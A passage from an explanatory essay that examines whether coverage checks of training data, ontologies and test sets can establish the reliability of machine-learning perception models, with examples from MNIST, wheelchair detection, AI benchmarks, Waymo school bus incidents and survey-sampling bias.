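Even perfect pairwise coverage would be a weak guarantee, because the formula counts a combination as covered even if it appears only once. Covering all 395 pairs takes at least 24 images, because there are 24 pairs of vehicle type and occlusion, and a few dozen well-chosen images would probably be enough. That is too few to train a detector, so developers need to require a minimum number of examples for each pair, which the standard formula leaves out.

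Developers also have to divide a continuous quantity such as light into levels before they can count anything, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) points out. Merging levels can raise the score, just as merging kinds can.

### Whether coverage goes along with accuracy

Some critics have claimed that combinatorial coverage is not correlated with a model's errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations from 15 to 90 degrees. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 75% at 30 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees.

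Cody and colleagues described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether the digit had a closed loop, how bright the image was on average, and where it fell on a map of the images. To make the map, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it. They reduced those numbers to two dimensions and divided the resulting square into 25 regions. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its values appeared in the training data.

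At 30 degrees, the classifier correctly classified 76% of the covered images and 51% of the others. It was more accurate on covered images at every angle, so a missing pair is a useful warning that a model may fail. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* also cites a study in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model.

Covered images can still be misclassified. When the digits were rotated 90 degrees, 6,848 of the 10,000 images were covered, but the classifier was right on only 21% of those covered images. All their pairs of values had appeared in training, but a sideways digit can share those values with an upright one and still be quite a different input for the model. The next section covers other reasons why models fail on covered cases.

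Coverage of the whole set was an even poorer guide. A developer checking whether training data cover a domain would naturally measure the share of pairs in the domain that are missing from the training data. This share was 7% for digits rotated by 15 degrees, where accuracy was 95%, and also 7% for digits rotated by 75 degrees, where accuracy was 20%. Cody and colleagues emphasise the reverse measure, the share of training pairs that are missing from the rotated images, which rose steadily from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. This second measure can reveal that a model has moved to a different domain, but it does not measure what the training data lack.

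Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and accuracy in their first experiments, which left out the map. The other three factors hardly change when a digit is rotated, so they could not capture the rotation that was causing the errors. The researchers knew they had rotated the digits and could add a factor that responded to rotation, but engineers describing an open road don't have that advantage. The results do counter the critics, since coverage can correlate with accuracy, but only when the factors include whatever makes the task hard.

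### Adding probabilities to the description

An ontology records which situations can occur but not how often. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Hans-Werner Wiesbrock proposes adding the frequencies. His example is a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one with the numbers reversed. For a customer in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, it would be 90.7%.

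Writing down the frequencies of a complicated domain is hard because it has so many combinations of values. The emergency-vehicle scheme would need 34,992 probabilities, one for each complete description. Wiesbrock proposes asking engineers for the frequency of each value on its own instead. These frequencies, which statisticians call marginal distributions, take only 30 numbers for the same scheme.

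Marginal distributions do not determine how often values occur together. If a car meets fog on 5% of its journeys and drives at night on 40%, between 0% and 5% of its journeys could be on foggy nights. The share would be 2% if fog and darkness were independent. Engineers therefore also have to describe the dependencies, such as that fog is more common at night or, in Wiesbrock's example, that summer is warmer than winter. Algorithms then compute a coupling, which is a joint distribution with the given marginals, that also respects these dependencies.

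The result is a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of a whole situation from smaller conditional probabilities, such as the probability of fog given that it is night. Engineers could write these by hand, but one change to the list would force them to revise many of the probabilities. In Wiesbrock's method, they change the description and the software recalculates the probabilities. He calls the combination of ontology and probabilities a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) and demonstrates it on obstacle detection for automatic trains.

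A developer could use such a model to check a training set. If the model gives foggy nights as 2% of journeys, a representative set of 10,000 images should have about 200 of them, and a set with only three would clearly underrepresent them. Vonderhaar and colleagues assumed equal shares, which this method would replace with figures that someone can compare with the world. Wiesbrock lists this comparison with empirical statistics as one use of the method.

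Weather services can supply good frequencies for fog and rain, but hardly anyone has figures for events such as overturned ambulances, where accurate frequencies matter more. Mistakes about dependencies are also hard to spot, because a model could have the right frequencies for fog and for darkness but a badly wrong one for foggy nights.

Wiesbrock also criticises combinatorial testing for ignoring frequencies, and argues that its results are invalid without information about the target environment. He is right about tests that estimate a failure rate, but the criticism applies less to training data, which may need extra examples of rare hazards.

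Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock proposes a "uniformity hypothesis" as a rule for when to stop dividing. In software testing, this usually means that a system treats all inputs within one division alike. That assumption can fail badly if the factors are poorly chosen, as it did with the rotated digits. Upright and sideways digits shared the same pairs of values, but the classifier was nearly perfect on upright digits and mostly wrong on sideways ones.

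### Comparing methods for EASA

Ontologies and combinations are two of many ways to assess completeness. The MLEAP Consortium, made up of Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, reviewed more than 80 publications and tools for EASA's research project. It tried the most promising ones, first on small datasets and then on aviation data.

In one experiment, the consortium asked whether a dataset meant for research on machines that recognise and remove weeds would be good enough for a machine that worked in fields all over Europe. It compared the dataset, which had images of 69,714 plants, with a survey of weeds spreading in Europe, which listed 281 species in 48 families. The dataset had labels for only four species, each from a different family, and almost half of its plants belonged to one of these families. Despite its size, it was plainly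 incomplete for that purpose. The consortium suggests that developers could keep the dataset and narrow the domain, so that the machine has to recognise only the species the data represent well.

In another experiment, the evaluators had to choose the domain before they could check the data. The dataset contained voices from French television, and the intended system would help police compare a suspect's voice with a recording. The domain could be the whole French population over 13, since anyone could be a suspect, or a population resembling that of prisons. The consortium chose the general population because it thought fairness should come first. Compared with that population, the dataset had too many men, no teenagers and speakers from only one of six occupational groups. The same voices might have had different gaps compared with the prison population, and the evaluators could not have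 settled which comparison to make by collecting more data.

Another method finds combinations of attributes with too few examples. The consortium applied it to air traffic control recordings labelled with the speaker's gender, role and accent. The rarest pairs it found were of gender and accent, namely women with three of the accents, and the consortium recommends testing the model on such cases. However, many speakers had no known role, so the data could have had gaps that the method missed.

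Missing labels were a bigger obstacle with photographs of damaged aircraft. The domain included indoor and outdoor pictures, but the photographs weren't labeled as either, and the search for rare combinations depends on such labels. A team that wants to check its data against an ontology has to record the relevant properties of every image, which takes a lot of work if the team starts after collecting the images.

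Some methods need no such labels. The consortium used principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers so that similar images tend to lie close together on a plot. The dataset had only 28 training photographs of lightning damage. On the plot, some of the marked areas of damage formed a tight cluster and others lay scattered. The consortium could not tell whether the data covered a narrow range of damage poorly or only a small part of a wide range. When developers added altered copies of the photographs, the gaps on the plot filled in, which suggested that the data had become more complete.

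The consortium also measured the entropy of the images, which roughly indicates how much information they contain. By this measure, the altered copies added little complexity and mostly spread out the existing information. The entropy result is probably closer to the truth about completeness, since 28 photographs cannot supply kinds of damage that none of them shows. A developer who used only the plot would have formed a much more favorable impression of the data.

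None of the methods the consortium tried measured completeness by itself. Most were designed to assess data quality in general, and all of them needed experts to interpret the results. Methods that worked on images gave no useful results on speech. The consortium recommends combining several methods, including some used before training and some that use the trained model's behaviour to find weak spots in the data. It describes absolute assessment of completeness, which would compare any dataset with the real phenomena it is supposed to capture, as "an open challenge". As a first step, it suggests that developers document how they assessed completeness and why they chose those methods, so that experts can judge whether the assessment is good enough.

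These methods are better at finding gaps than at ruling them out. An evaluator can show convincingly that a weed dataset lacks 277 listed species or that a speech dataset has few women with a certain accent, but not that a dataset for an open domain includes everything important.

### Kinds that nobody listed

The main objection to all these checks is that a list contains only what someone thought of. Vonderhaar and colleagues removed tow trucks and haze, which were both on their list, and the queries returned zero. This shows that the queries can detect when listed items are missing, but not how much the list leaves out. The full dataset may have no photographs of rain, and the counts would not reveal this because the ontology has no entry for rain.

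Large public databases make the list less dependent on one team's imagination. They include entries that few engineers would have thought of, such as the rapid organ recovery ambulance. But encyclopedias cover types of vehicle better than they cover how a wet windscreen changes an image, and KBpedia had nothing on image quality.

Engineers can also extend the list as they learn from incident reports and recordings of test drives. NHTSA's letter to developers of driverless cars mentions flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones at emergency scenes, and a team could add all four to its ontology the same day. Photographs already in a dataset sometimes contain unlisted things too. In the weed dataset, 13,256 plants, or 19%, belonged to none of the four labelled species and had grown in the experimental plots without being planted.

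Using incident reports to add situations to the list works well for those that are common or cause noticeable failures. It works less well for rare ones, because a car may have to fail at an emergency scene before anyone adds such scenes. Incident reports also describe what went wrong more often than why. A report that a car drove past a flare does not establish that the training data lacked flares, so engineers still have to investigate. If a car gets through a new situation safely, there may be no report at all. Later evidence on testing can partly answer the statistical question of how much remains unseen.

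Every addition also makes the check harder to pass. If Vonderhaar and colleagues added rain with three levels (none, light and heavy), the number of pairs would rise from 395 to 485 and the number of complete descriptions from 34,992 to 104,976. Someone would have to label every photograph again. If all the photographs showed no rain, the pairwise coverage of the full, unchanged dataset would fall from at most 94% to at most 83%.

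A team that keeps improving its description of the domain may report lower coverage than a team that stopped early. Comparing two developers' coverage scores requires measuring both against the same description, preferably one that neither developer wrote alone.

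## Why models trained on broad data still fail

Filling gaps in data often helps, but a model can still learn the wrong thing from data with no obvious gaps, and even very good models fail on kinds of input that they usually handle well. These failures count against premise 3, by which a model will be reliable across a domain if it learns from data that passes every check against a good description of that domain. Vonderhaar and colleagues make the more cautious claim that complete data gives a model the best opportunity to learn unbiased features.

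### Adding what was missing

The best-documented repair concerns people in wheelchairs. In *A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021) set out to describe what a pedestrian can look like. They gathered words that books, dictionaries and encyclopedias associate with "pedestrian", kept those closest in meaning, and arranged them in an ontology-like network of topics and relations. "Wheelchair" scored high, but four of the five well-known image collections they examined had no wheelchairs.

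They then took a detector already trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They added 608 photographs of people in wheelchairs to the training set, about 0.5% of the new total, and trained the detector further. They tested it on 106 other photographs of wheelchair users and 7,077 ordinary ones from COCO.

| Test photographs | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
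| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair users | 0.872 | 0.943 | 0.153 | 0.764 |
| Ordinary | 0.745 | 0.747 | 0.324 | 0.329 |
| Both together | 0.749 | 0.747 | 0.311 | 0.327 |

The detector missed 5.7% of the people in the wheelchair photographs, down from 12.8%, and made far fewer false detections. Results on ordinary photographs hardly changed. A defender of premise 3 would hope for this outcome, since a description of the domain revealed a gap, a few hundred photographs filled it, and the model improved where the gap had been.

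The size of the improvement depends on how annotators draw boxes. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps enough with the annotators' box. In this version, the annotators drew one box around the person and the chair together. The original detector had learned to box people alone, so some of its detections of wheelchair users were probably marked wrong. Barzamini and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate boxes for person and chair. Their table gives the original detector a recall of 0.751 on the wheelchair photographs and 0.935 on the combined set, but these rows are almost certainly swapped, because adding 106 photographs to a set of 7,077 others could not raise recall from about 0.745 to 0.935. If the rows are switched back, recall on wheelchair users rose only from 0.935 to 0.957, while precision rose from 0.162 to 0.485.

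On that reading, the original detector already found most wheelchair users, and the new photographs mainly reduced false detections. The test photographs came from the same two collections as the new ones, so the gain may be smaller for wheelchair users on real streets.

*WheelPose* (2024) describes a similar repair for software that estimates the position of a person's limbs. After further training on synthetic images of wheelchair users, a model detected some people it had previously missed entirely. Gaps like this are still common. According to *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of pedestrians with mobility aids, existing public datasets sort road users into broad classes such as pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks. A developer who counts examples by those classes cannot tell how many wheelchair users a dataset contains.

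### Variety without a list

A follow-up experiment compared adding targeted images to a training set with adding random ones. In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) started with CityPersons, a set of street photographs. They used software to list relationships such as "woman carrying purse" in this and four other collections. In the other four, they found 2,797 images showing relationships that CityPersons lacked, and they added 1,992 of these to the training set.

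They scored detectors by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. One detector's score rose from 0.38 to 0.60 with the targeted images and to 0.58 with the same number of randomly chosen images, so about nine-tenths of the gain came without any targeting. The relative gap was slightly wider when they required boxes to match more closely (0.21 against 0.18), but these are small differences between single scores.

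The experiment supports the view that varied data makes models more robust, but gives much less support to the view that developers need a description of the domain to get that benefit. It also doesn't cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because no detector was trained on an equal number of extra CityPersons images. Of the 841 test images, 395 came from outside CityPersons, which favoured detectors trained on the other collections.

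In the same experiment, a different type of network trained on the same original images scored 0.57 instead of 0.38. This improvement of 0.19 was nearly as large as the gain from adding the missing images. Two developers could therefore present the same evidence about their data and have models of very different quality.

### Failures on easy questions

The best current evidence that broad training does not guarantee reliability comes from general-purpose AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Within each of the 136 families of four questions, details such as names or layout change, but the task and its difficulty stay the same.

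Each model answered each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get every answer right if it answered all four questions in a family four times each. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

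C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. One wrong answer in six cuts this chance from 1 to a third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

A model that failed at random on 3% of tries would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The best models do better because their failures are concentrated on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest score, got 97.8% of questions right on one try and would get 97.9% right at least once in four tries. Trying again hardly helped, so nearly all its failures recurred on the same questions. If a car's detector fails this way, a second look at the same scene will probably not correct the mistake.

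Models also failed on some questions of a kind while solving others. Most models solved at least one question in every family, which suggests that they had the necessary skill. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had just one failure in four questions. A developer who saw a model solve three questions of a kind would have little warning that it would fail on the fourth. A model can learn most of a kind of input and still fail on particular members, and completeness covers only whether the model had the chance to learn that kind.

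Settings chosen after training also affect performance. With the same training data, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the 16-answer measure when it answered with almost no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision questions. Visual errors made up 73% of wrong answers.

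These scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier group had failed. The models' training data is also not described, so readers can't tell from these results which failures involve kinds of question that the data covered well. People make mistakes too, and individuals answered the original question of each family correctly 90.8% of the time. The results do establish that a model can have a high average score and evident skill at a task, yet still fail consistently on some easy cases.

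### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If most photographs of fire engines show them in front of fire stations, a model can do well by recognising the stations. It will then miss a fire engine on a motorway, even if the dataset has thousands of correctly labelled photographs of fire engines.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, about 8% of wrong answers fit this pattern or came close to it. The model gave the usual answer to a famous riddle even though a crucial condition had changed, or it accepted a false premise. The figure is approximate because another AI model sorted the errors by cause, and Kelly and colleagues checked only some of them by hand. The original model in *WheelPose* made a comparable visual mistake. When a person's legs were hidden, it tended to mark parts of the wheelchair as legs. Legs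 are usually where the chair's frame was, so this would be a good guess for most people.

Developers can break a known shortcut by adding counterexamples. For example, if a list of combinations shows that fire engines always appear with fire stations, developers can add photographs of fire engines on motorways. But a photograph contains countless details that could serve as shortcuts, and developers can count only those they thought to label.

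Underspecification is a related problem. It occurs when many models fit the data equally well but behave differently in use. Suppose every ambulance in a dataset has both a light bar and reflective stripes, and no other vehicle has either. Let L be 1 if a vehicle has a visible light bar and 0 if not, and let S be the same for stripes. A simple model calculates

score = a × L + b × S

and answers "ambulance" if the score is at least 0.5. Any positive a and b that add up to 1 give a perfect result on the training set, and on a test set drawn from the same source. Now snow covers the stripes of a real ambulance. A model with a = 0.9 gives it a score of 0.9 and recognises it. A model with a = 0.1 gives it a score of 0.1 and misses it. Nothing in the data favours one model over the other, so an accident of training, such as the random numbers from which it started, can decide which one the developer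 gets.

In this case, adding photographs of ambulances with hidden stripes would be enough to rule out the second model. But a large network has millions of such quantities to set, and no practical dataset determines them all.

Models with similar average scores can have different weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 93.4% of questions correctly on one try and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 92.5%. On the 16-answer measure, Fable was 14.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini on vision and 10 points behind on mathematical and symbolic tasks, though the margins of error are wide. Different companies trained these models on different data, so this is not underspecification in the strict sense.

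Other failures are common to many models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, all eight models failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs, including 61.8% of the counting items. Accidents of training are unlikely to explain failures that all the models share. The models might have the same gap in their training data or the same weakness in how they process images, or some of the answer keys might be wrong. Developers cannot tell which of these is the cause from the failure alone, so they should not assume that more photographs will fix it.

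### Wrong labels

A coverage check counts labels, so a delivery van labelled "ambulance" counts as an ambulance. The dataset can look complete even if it contains errors that the model learns. Sunny's less accurate loan model, which was trained on partly randomised answers, is an extreme example.

Random labeling errors are often less dangerous than systematic ones, because a model with enough data can partly average them out. If annotators always label private ambulances as vans, a model that learns their rule perfectly will also classify private ambulances as vans, and it will score highly on a test set labeled the same way.

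Developers often ask several people to label each example and take the majority answer. The people who answered the final questions in *Humanity's First Exam* were wrong 9.2% of the time. If three such people labelled a picture and made their mistakes independently, at least two would be wrong about 2.4% of the time. But mistakes are not always independent. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people gave the same sort of wrong answer, a real treaty, so a majority vote would have recorded the mistake as correct.

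Even careful developers produce many doubtful examples. Kelly and colleagues confirmed that people could solve 251 families of questions, then audited the families and discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong answers, variants that changed the task, or trouble with automatic grading. Few developers could examine every photograph in a large training set as closely.

### Rare groups and new combinations

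Training usually minimises a model's average error over the training set. Each kind of input counts in proportion to its share of the data, so errors on rare kinds have little influence on the result.

Suppose overturned ambulances make up 1% of a training set. One version of a model gets 2% of ordinary scenes and 40% of overturned ambulances wrong, for an average error of 2.38%. Another gets 2.5% of ordinary scenes and 5% of overturned ambulances wrong, for an average of about 2.53%. Training to minimise average error favours the first version, though most passengers would prefer the second. This can happen even with a dataset that is complete by any reasonable minimum, since it might contain thousands of overturned ambulances.

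In the wheelchair experiment, recall on wheelchair users rose from 0.872 to 0.943, but recall on the combined test set slipped from 0.749 to 0.747 because ordinary photographs vastly outnumbered the rest. A developer who chose the model with the higher overall recall would have rejected the one that had improved on wheelchair users.

Developers can give rare kinds of example more weight in training, or train the model to minimise its error on whichever kind it handles worst. Both methods require labels that identify the rare kinds. Neither adds variety to the data, so a large network may memorise the few rare examples it has and still fail on new ones.

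A useful model also has to handle many combinations that its training data lacks, because no dataset can include them all. Models often succeed at this. The detector in the wheelchair study had learned about people and chairs from COCO, and it found most people in wheelchairs before it was trained on any of the 608 added photographs. The original model in *WheelPose* often did very well when wheelchair users faced the camera, but it struggled in some scenes where parts of the body were hidden.

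A small change to a question can make most models fail it. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same variant, and 72% of all answers to it were wrong, compared with about 3% for the other three questions. Reviewers had confirmed that all four required the same reasoning and had clear answers. It is unknown whether the models had trained on anything like the difficult variant, but anyone classifying the questions by the skill they require would have put all four in the same category.

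### Changes after release

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build or test a model and the inputs the model receives in use. It can exist from the first day if a developer collects a car's training photographs in one country and sells the car in another. It can also develop later, as cities repaint ambulances or change road layouts.

Datasets made for the same purpose can differ widely in content. When Barzamini and colleagues compared five image datasets of people and pedestrians, one had 250 relationships that appeared in none of the others, and another had 231. They also cite research in which most leading pedestrian detectors did well on the datasets they were trained on but poorly on others. A dataset can therefore seem varied to its developers but still cover only a narrow range of the world's streets.

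*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues that developers must keep revising their case for a system's safety after release, because streets are too complex and unpredictable to model fully in advance. A claim that training data is complete needs the same revision, because it holds only for a stated place and period.

The system around a model can also change. A self-driving car might have one component that predicts what other vehicles will do and another that uses those predictions to decide how to drive. Updating the first component changes the second's inputs, even if the streets stay the same. Something like this seems to have happened at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

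### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses in autumn 2025, though they had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. That mileage doesn't measure how many stopped school buses were in Waymo's training data.

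Waymo explained the failure in the recall report it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. The rule against blocking others predated the update but caused this behaviour only afterwards.

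By this account, the cars had already begun to respond correctly to the bus, and the mistake came from how two parts of the system worked together. Waymo doesn't mention training data as a cause or say which parts were learned from examples. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. That December, the school district in Austin, Texas, lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for tests, as School Transportation News reported in *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo also said that it had collected data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions" and that its performance had improved materially, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars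 caught illegally passing school buses*. Collecting such data is a sensible precaution, but it does not prove that the earlier data lacked those patterns.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus in clear weather and daylight, then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This preliminary account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Investigators had not yet determined the probable cause.

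In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said its fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

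School buses with flashing lights are common on American roads, so any sensible list of what a self-driving car must handle would include them. The known causes of the incidents include a software update and a human mistake, and a check of the training data would have caught neither. Missing data may still have contributed to some of the unexplained incidents. But even a perfect coverage report, shown to passengers in July 2025, would have given them no warning of what the August update would do.

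### When coverage is enough

A model can sometimes handle kinds of input that its training data lacks. The detector in the wheelchair study needed only the label "person", and it found most wheelchair users without the added photographs. But the detector trained without tow trucks missed them all, because it had no label for them. Developers rarely know in advance which missing kinds a model will handle, so they can't rely on it to do so where errors can kill. A detector that misses only 6% of wheelchair users is still far from safe if nothing else in the car compensates.

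Coverage can come close to being sufficient when a domain has few inputs and the right answer changes gradually. Suppose f(x) is the right answer for input x and m(x) is the model's answer. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example, e the model's largest error on any training example, and a and b the fastest rates at which f and m can change. Then

|m(x) − f(x)| ≤ e + (a + b) × r.

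For example, a model might estimate a car's stopping distance from its speed, with a training example at every whole kilometre per hour. Every speed in the range is then within 0.5 km/h of an example. Suppose the model's error is at most 0.5 metres on each example, and both the true distance and the model's estimate change by at most 1 metre per km/h. Then the model's error is at most 1.5 metres at every speed in the range.

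Even this guarantee needs more than coverage, because the data determine r, but developers have to examine the finished model to find e and b. The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten values for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, and ten values for each of 20 inputs make 10^20. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 inputs. In photographs, the right answer also often changes abruptly. A school bus with its red lights on may differ from one with its lights off by only a few pixels, yet the car has to stop only when the lights are on.

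Coverage is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for reliability in a model that reads camera images on open roads. A gap in the data is a good reason to expect trouble, particularly if the missing kind of example needs its own label. Having no known gaps is a much weaker reason to expect reliability, because developers still don't know what the model learned, how the rest of the car will use its outputs, or what will change after release. They have to run the model to find out how reliable it is.

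## How far a test set can vouch for the whole domain

Premise 3 also requires developers to confirm that a model is reliable, which they usually infer from its error rate on a test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), this inference requires that the test examples be drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that future inputs come from the same distribution.

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets almost never meet these conditions. They conclude that a good test score guarantees nothing about real-world performance, and that larger test sets will not help. One of the calculations behind this conclusion is wrong, but their main objection still holds.

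### How developers collect test images

Random sampling selects examples by chance and gives every example in the domain some chance of selection. Developers of image datasets rarely work this way. They choose classes, often decide how many images they want in each, and then collect the images from search engines or with their own cameras. Statisticians call this quota sampling. Vonderhaar and colleagues did roughly this when they set out to collect 84 images of each type of emergency vehicle from Google Images.

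Within each quota, collectors tend to take what is easiest to get. They may use the top results of an internet search, or end up with more sunny scenes than dark ones. People pose when they know someone is photographing them, and volunteers who contribute pictures may live in different places from everyone else. The result is selection bias, an error that arises because collectors are more likely to gather some kinds of examples than others.

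A quota sample can still give a reliable estimate, but only under assumptions that Goldman and Tsotsos consider hard to prove. The choice within each quota has to be fairly random, and the real size of each group has to come from a reliable outside source. The uncollected images also have to resemble the collected ones, which nobody can check from the collected images alone. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite an experiment in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets, even though researchers had assembled them by the same process as the originals.

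### The error formula

To measure the damage, imagine a list of every image that the model could ever receive. Goldman and Tsotsos give this formula for the error of a test result:

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × ((N − 1)/n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the accuracy measured on the test set and the model's true accuracy on the whole list. The symbols on the right mean the following:

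- N is the number of images on the list, and n is the number in the test set.
- ρ is the correlation, across the whole list, between being in the test set (1 if an image is in it, 0 if not) and being classified correctly (1 or 0). It is positive if collectors favour images that the model gets right.
- E[ρ²] is the average of ρ² over all the test sets that the same method of collection might produce.
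- σ² is the variance of correctness across the list. If the true accuracy is a, it equals a × (1 − a), which is at most 1/4.

The formula comes from work on surveys by Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. For any single test set, Meng's version is exact and needs no assumptions about how anyone collected it:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

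Random sampling makes the correlation zero on average and its square about 1/N. This cancels the N in the formula, so the error depends almost entirely on the sample size n. Meng compares random sampling to stirring soup before tasting it, since one spoonful of well-stirred soup is enough however big the pot. A random test set of 10,000 images would measure an error rate of about 4% to within 0.4 percentage points, whether the domain had a million images or 10^20.

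Without random sampling, developers need to know ρ, but they can't estimate it from the test set alone. Every image there has the value 1 for "in the test set", and a correlation can't be calculated when one variable is constant. They need either a random sample for comparison or reliable knowledge of how the test images were selected.

### Half of all possible images

Goldman and Tsotsos set ρ² in the formula to 0.01, which means a correlation of 0.1, a value that social scientists consider small. If the test set contains half of all possible images, the mean squared error is about 0.01 × 1 × 1/4, or 1/400, and its square root is 5%. They infer that measuring a model's accuracy to within five percentage points takes at least half the population, or 5 × 10^19 images for a domain of 10^20.

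This inference fails because a correlation of 0.1 is impossible for any realistic test set. The same paper gives n/(N − n) as the upper limit for E[ρ²] when the test set is smaller than half the population. By this limit, the correlation can reach 0.1 only if the test set contains about 1% of all possible images. For a test set of a billion images out of 10^20, it cannot exceed about 0.000003. Putting 0.1 into the formula would give a difference of about 15,800 between the measured and true accuracy, although both have to lie between 0 and 1.

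The limit applies to a model that is right half the time, as does the value of 1/4 for σ². For a more accurate model, a correlation that makes it look better than it is would have an even lower limit. Meng warns readers to check that the correlations they assume are possible, and gives almost the same example, in which 1% of voters are sampled, the vote is evenly split, and the correlation can't exceed about 0.1.

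Goldman and Tsotsos also substitute the limit into the formula and find that the mean squared error can be as large as σ² whatever the size of the test set, so they call the limit useless as a guarantee. This is correct, but it describes the worst case, in which a test set might contain only images that the model gets right. Most developers know enough about their collection to rule that out, though they can seldom say how large the bias is.

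### A bias that more data does not shrink

*Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) writes the same error in a form that makes the surviving objection easier to see:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = covariance between selection and correctness ÷ (n/N)

If developers collect ten times as many images of every kind, the covariance and the sampling fraction n/N both grow tenfold, so the error does not change.

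Take a domain in which 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard. A model gets 99% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right, so its true error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%.

Now let collectors pick up hard inputs at half the rate of easy ones, perhaps because fewer people take photographs in fog. Hard inputs then make up 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, of the test set. The expected error rate on the test set is

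0.947 × 1% + 0.053 × 30% ≈ 2.5%.

| Images in the test set | Expected error rate | Typical 95% confidence interval | Contains the true 3.9%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 2.5% | 1.0% to 4.1% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 2.2% to 2.8% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 2.50% to 2.56% | No |

The larger test sets are worse in one respect, because their narrow confidence intervals exclude the true error rate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A test set collected this way, however large, estimates the error rate no more accurately than a random sample of about 200 images.

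With a billion test images out of 10^20, the correlation in this example is about 0.0000002, which is about 2,000 times the value random sampling would typically give. Social science standards for a "small" correlation are therefore unhelpful here. Developers would do better to ask how much more likely they were to collect an easy image than a hard one.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the effect on real AI outputs. They used conversations in which people had rated every response from a language model, so the true averages were known. They then drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to be included as the others, and analysed them as if they were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between rejection and selection was only 0.029. The bias persisted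 as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time.

Meng used a pre-election survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump in the 2016 US presidential election and saying so to pollsters. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of 400.

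### Comparing two models

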